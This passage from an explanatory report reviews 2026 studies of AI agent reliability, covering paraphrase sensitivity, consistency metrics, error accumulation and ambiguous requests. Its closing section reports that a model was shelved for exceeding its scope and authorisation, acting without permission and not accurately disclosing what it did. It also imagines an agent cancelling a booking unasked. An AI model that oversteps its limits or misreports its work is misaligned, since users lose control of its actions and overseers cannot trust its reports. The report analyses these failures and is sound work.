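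*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's size affects its response to rewording by asking 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and confirmed 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. The table shows the Qwen3 family's results on school maths problems.

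| Parameters | Correct in the original wording | Conflicting results across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 47.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 31.7% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 23.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 16.5% |

The largest model has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and gave conflicting results about a third as often. Most of that improvement was already present at 14 billion parameters. Across the family, reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but conflicts remained. The study tested single answers from models that were not the strongest even when it appeared, so its results are better evidence of the trend than of how often current agents would give conflicting results.

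### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a broader test on agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

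Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Data and tools changed format, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- Tool calls failed at random, for example with a timeout.

To measure outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's five runs on a task that succeed. Then

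C = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task gets the maximum score of 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four runs or only one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two.

Prompt robustness compares two averages:

R = accuracy on the paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, R is 0.9.

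The overall reliability score also includes how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Larger models were generally more robust, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

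The models differed more in how they handled paraphrases than in how they handled the other changes. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task in τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas an agent that reads a GAIA web question slightly differently may run a completely different search. That seems plausible, and it means that good results on airline tasks may not carry over to more open-ended work. Even on airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common rule violation, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

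Renamed fields and failed tool calls did little harm to most models, but the result for failed calls may be weak evidence about the agents. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, it then tries up to three times to recover on its own, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so if the real code works the same way, only about 2% of calls reach the agent as errors.

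The comparisons by size and reasoning are also less controlled than those within the Qwen3 family. "Small" models are those that providers offer as fast and cheap, and they differ from the large ones in training as well as size. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models kept their default settings, which may have made them look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions.

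### What the averages conceal

A ratio of average accuracies can stay at 1 even when paraphrasing makes a model fail some tasks it had passed and pass others it had failed. In Faghih and colleagues' data, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 16.9% of a set of questions about common misconceptions in the original wording and 18.3% across all wordings. The Princeton formula would give it a perfect R of 1. Yet for 39% of the questions, whether the answer was judged right, wrong or not attempted depended on the wording.

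A more direct measure would count the tasks whose outcome changes with the wording and compare that count with the number whose outcome changes between identical runs. The τ-bench averages are also coarse, since each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost 4 percentage points.

Some paraphrases change more than the wording. One sample task from the study is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which supplies the answers to two of the steps. The protocol removes formatting leftovers and very short paraphrases, but the study describes no check that the meaning stayed the same. Paraphrases that make a task easier can offset harmful ones in the average, so R may be too high.

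The consistency formula has a different weakness, which matters for the claim about size. Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks five times each:

| Model | Results | Accuracy | All five runs succeed | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Always solves four, never solves six | 40% | 40% of tasks | 1.00 |
| Large | Always solves six, solves four in three runs of five | 84% | 60% of tasks | 0.62 |

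If the six tasks the large model reliably solves include the four the small model reliably solves, the large model is at least as good on every task and reliable on more of them. It is less consistent only because it sometimes succeeds where the small model never does. Rabanser and colleagues recognise this effect in their results, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

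They also respond to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. In their view, this is true only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. But their own formula links the two well before that point. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so for an overall accuracy a,

C ≥ (2a − 1)².

Consistency (C) can be as low as 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90% and at least 0.96 at 99%. It can therefore lag behind capability for a long time on hard tasks, but it must be high on tasks that a model almost always solves.

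### Evidence that newer models are steadier

This helps to explain why other studies report that stronger models are more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks made up of dependent calls to software services, running each task five times. Each model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. For GPT-5.4-mini, that share was 26.3 percentage points below its average success rate, while for the leading models the gap was only 1.8 to 3.8 points.

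In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer model generations likewise solved tasks within their reach more often in repeated attempts, on every benchmark except one about health. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) found that success over repeated tool calls still declined, but less than in earlier work, where some models lost almost half their score by the fourth repeat.

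So better models seem to become steadier on tasks they can already do, while each improvement also brings new tasks that they can do only some of the time. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary on the Princeton project's website, goes further and concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. It argues that larger models vary more between runs because they have more solution paths available. The study didn't test that explanation, and part of the pattern could come from the formula.

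Zhou and colleagues had already claimed in a 2024 *Nature* paper, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable. Results from models of that period can't show whether this is true of models in late 2026. Progress has also been uneven across the failures in this report. The performance loss when a request arrives in pieces fell only from 39% to 33%, while the best models' scores on repeatedly edited documents rose several-fold.

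### Fewer errors per step

Small improvements matter most in long runs. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps H an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

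| Success per step | 100 steps all succeed | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent take ten times as many steps with the same overall reliability. Failures would still occur, and a user who needs the whole run to succeed 99% of the time could trust the better agent with only ten steps.

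The length of task a model can do depends on the success rate required. The research organisation METR measures task length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and Sinha and colleagues cite its finding that the length at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Under the formula, a model's length at 80% success is about a third of its length at 50%. A measured ratio below a third would suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, while a higher ratio would suggest that errors become more frequent as a run goes on.

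In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, errors became more frequent as the task went on. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first step right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without reasoning, gave the correct total less than half the time. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns than smaller ones.

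To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more of those answers were wrong, the more mistakes the models made, and making the models larger did not fix this. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

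That is good evidence that reasoning can remove one cause of drift that increasing model size does not, at least on this task. The result may not carry over fully to agents. The reasoning models ignored their earlier answers and worked out each turn from scratch, which is harder for an agent whose earlier actions have changed a database. Sinha and colleagues report that agents on more realistic benchmarks still suffered from the effect. Keeping a running total also requires no interpretation, so a model could do it perfectly for 2,000 steps and still misunderstand a word like "trip".

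*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Success per step rose with model size, but size accounted for only about 13% of the variation between models (a correlation of 0.36). The study concludes that as tasks get longer, every model's success rate must eventually fall below any target. This follows if mistakes are permanent, but an agent that checks its work after each change and can reverse mistakes doesn't have to get every step right the first time.

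### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

An agent that misreads a request at random can be caught by running it again or comparing several runs. An agent that always counts travel credit as money back will give the same wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In the simplest case, an agent keeps the traveller's room with probability p and the researchers use squared error. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p).

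| Room kept | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| In 60% of runs | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| In 99% of runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The last agent has the most incoherent errors and by far the fewest of them.

Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share due to variance also fell with size, while on the hardest it stayed the same or rose, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. They conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. That may be right, but the measure is a share, so it can rise while both kinds of failure become rarer. (The results on size used a different formula from the one in the table, so the arithmetic doesn't explain the trend away.)

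When a model reasoned for longer than usual on a question, its errors varied more, but giving it a larger reasoning budget somewhat reduced the share of its errors due to variance. This may be because unusually long reasoning is often a sign that the model is struggling, rather than the cause of the problem. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the request has two readings

Suppose that 70% of customers who write "cancel my trip" want everything cancelled, and 30% want to keep a room that someone else will use. Nothing in their messages or the company's records tells the two groups apart. If the agent can't ask, and chooses the first reading with probability q, its chance of being right is

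0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The agent does best by always choosing the first reading, which is right 70% of the time. If it instead chose each reading as often as customers meant that reading, it would be right 58% of the time. A stronger model could close that 12-point gap, but more size, training or reasoning would not take it past 70%.

Reaching that limit would also make the agent look more reliable than it is. It would treat each customer the same way in every run, giving it a perfect consistency score of 1, and it would probably treat every paraphrase the same way too. The 30% who wanted to keep a room would lose it every time, and a second run or a majority vote wouldn't help them.

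The chance of failure grows with each detail a task leaves out, as it does with each added step. If a task leaves out five independent details, and the most likely choice for each is right 70% of the time, an agent that can't ask will get all five right only about 17% of the time, even if it carries out its plan without mistakes.

The argument depends on the information really being missing. If half of the hotel bookings listed who would stay in the room, an agent that checked could be right on all of those and on 70% of the rest, which is 85% overall. A stronger model may be better at finding such clues, which were common in the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined. But if a summary has deleted the traveller's condition and the agent can't recover it, a stronger model is no better off than if she had never written it.

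Definitions that people choose for themselves, such as the manager's "active customer", put a similar limit on how well an agent can guess, even if the concepts of capable models converge. This limit applies only to getting the exact result right. An agent in doubt can still choose an action that the customer can correct later, such as canceling the flights and leaving the hotel booked.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) advises developers to clarify a task before they switch models, because ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The study reports the effect of ambiguity as a standardised difference of 0.74 and the effect of the model as 8% of the variance. The two effects are closer in size than these measures suggest, since a difference of 0.74 between two groups of equal size corresponds to about 12% of the variance. The models compared included GPT-4.1-mini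 and Llama 3.3 70B, and a choice between newer and older generations might matter more.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Even the best models' results still vary on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 software tasks, with five runs per task. Scoring gave partial credit for incomplete work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which was not a significant difference. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

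The researchers, who work for Toptal, a network of freelance experts, chose tasks because they were hard for current models, so that figure would be much lower for everyday work. They also excluded any task that depended on facts found nowhere in the project, so missing information should explain few of these failures. Each task had only one wording, so the results don't measure prompt sensitivity. SWE-Clar is probably the closest measurement of misunderstanding in these models, and there even GPT-6 Astra failed a third of the jobs after asking questions.

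Models also differ in how consistent their results are when a task is repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share whose result changed ranged from 18% for the model it calls GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time. The comparison between models is rough because they had originally passed different numbers of the 50 tasks, and results on borderline tasks change more easily.

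In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

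This doesn't prove that the model misread its instructions. An agent can understand a limit and still exceed it to finish the job, and false reports about its own work are a different problem from misunderstanding someone else's words. The press reports include no failure rates or transcripts that would distinguish these possibilities. One test would be to copy the conversation up to the point just before the model overstepped, then ask the model in that copy what it is allowed to do.

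The episode shows that a newer model can be better at completing tasks and worse at staying within their limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it is hard to balance this kind of persistence with keeping an agent within its scope. OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI therefore seems to see the problem as one of training rather than size.

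Persistence can also make a misreading more harmful. Suppose the traveller's agent tries to cancel her flights and the airline's system replies that they belong to a package. An agent that gives up easily would stop and tell her, and she would mention the hotel, whereas a more persistent agent might cancel the package without asking her.
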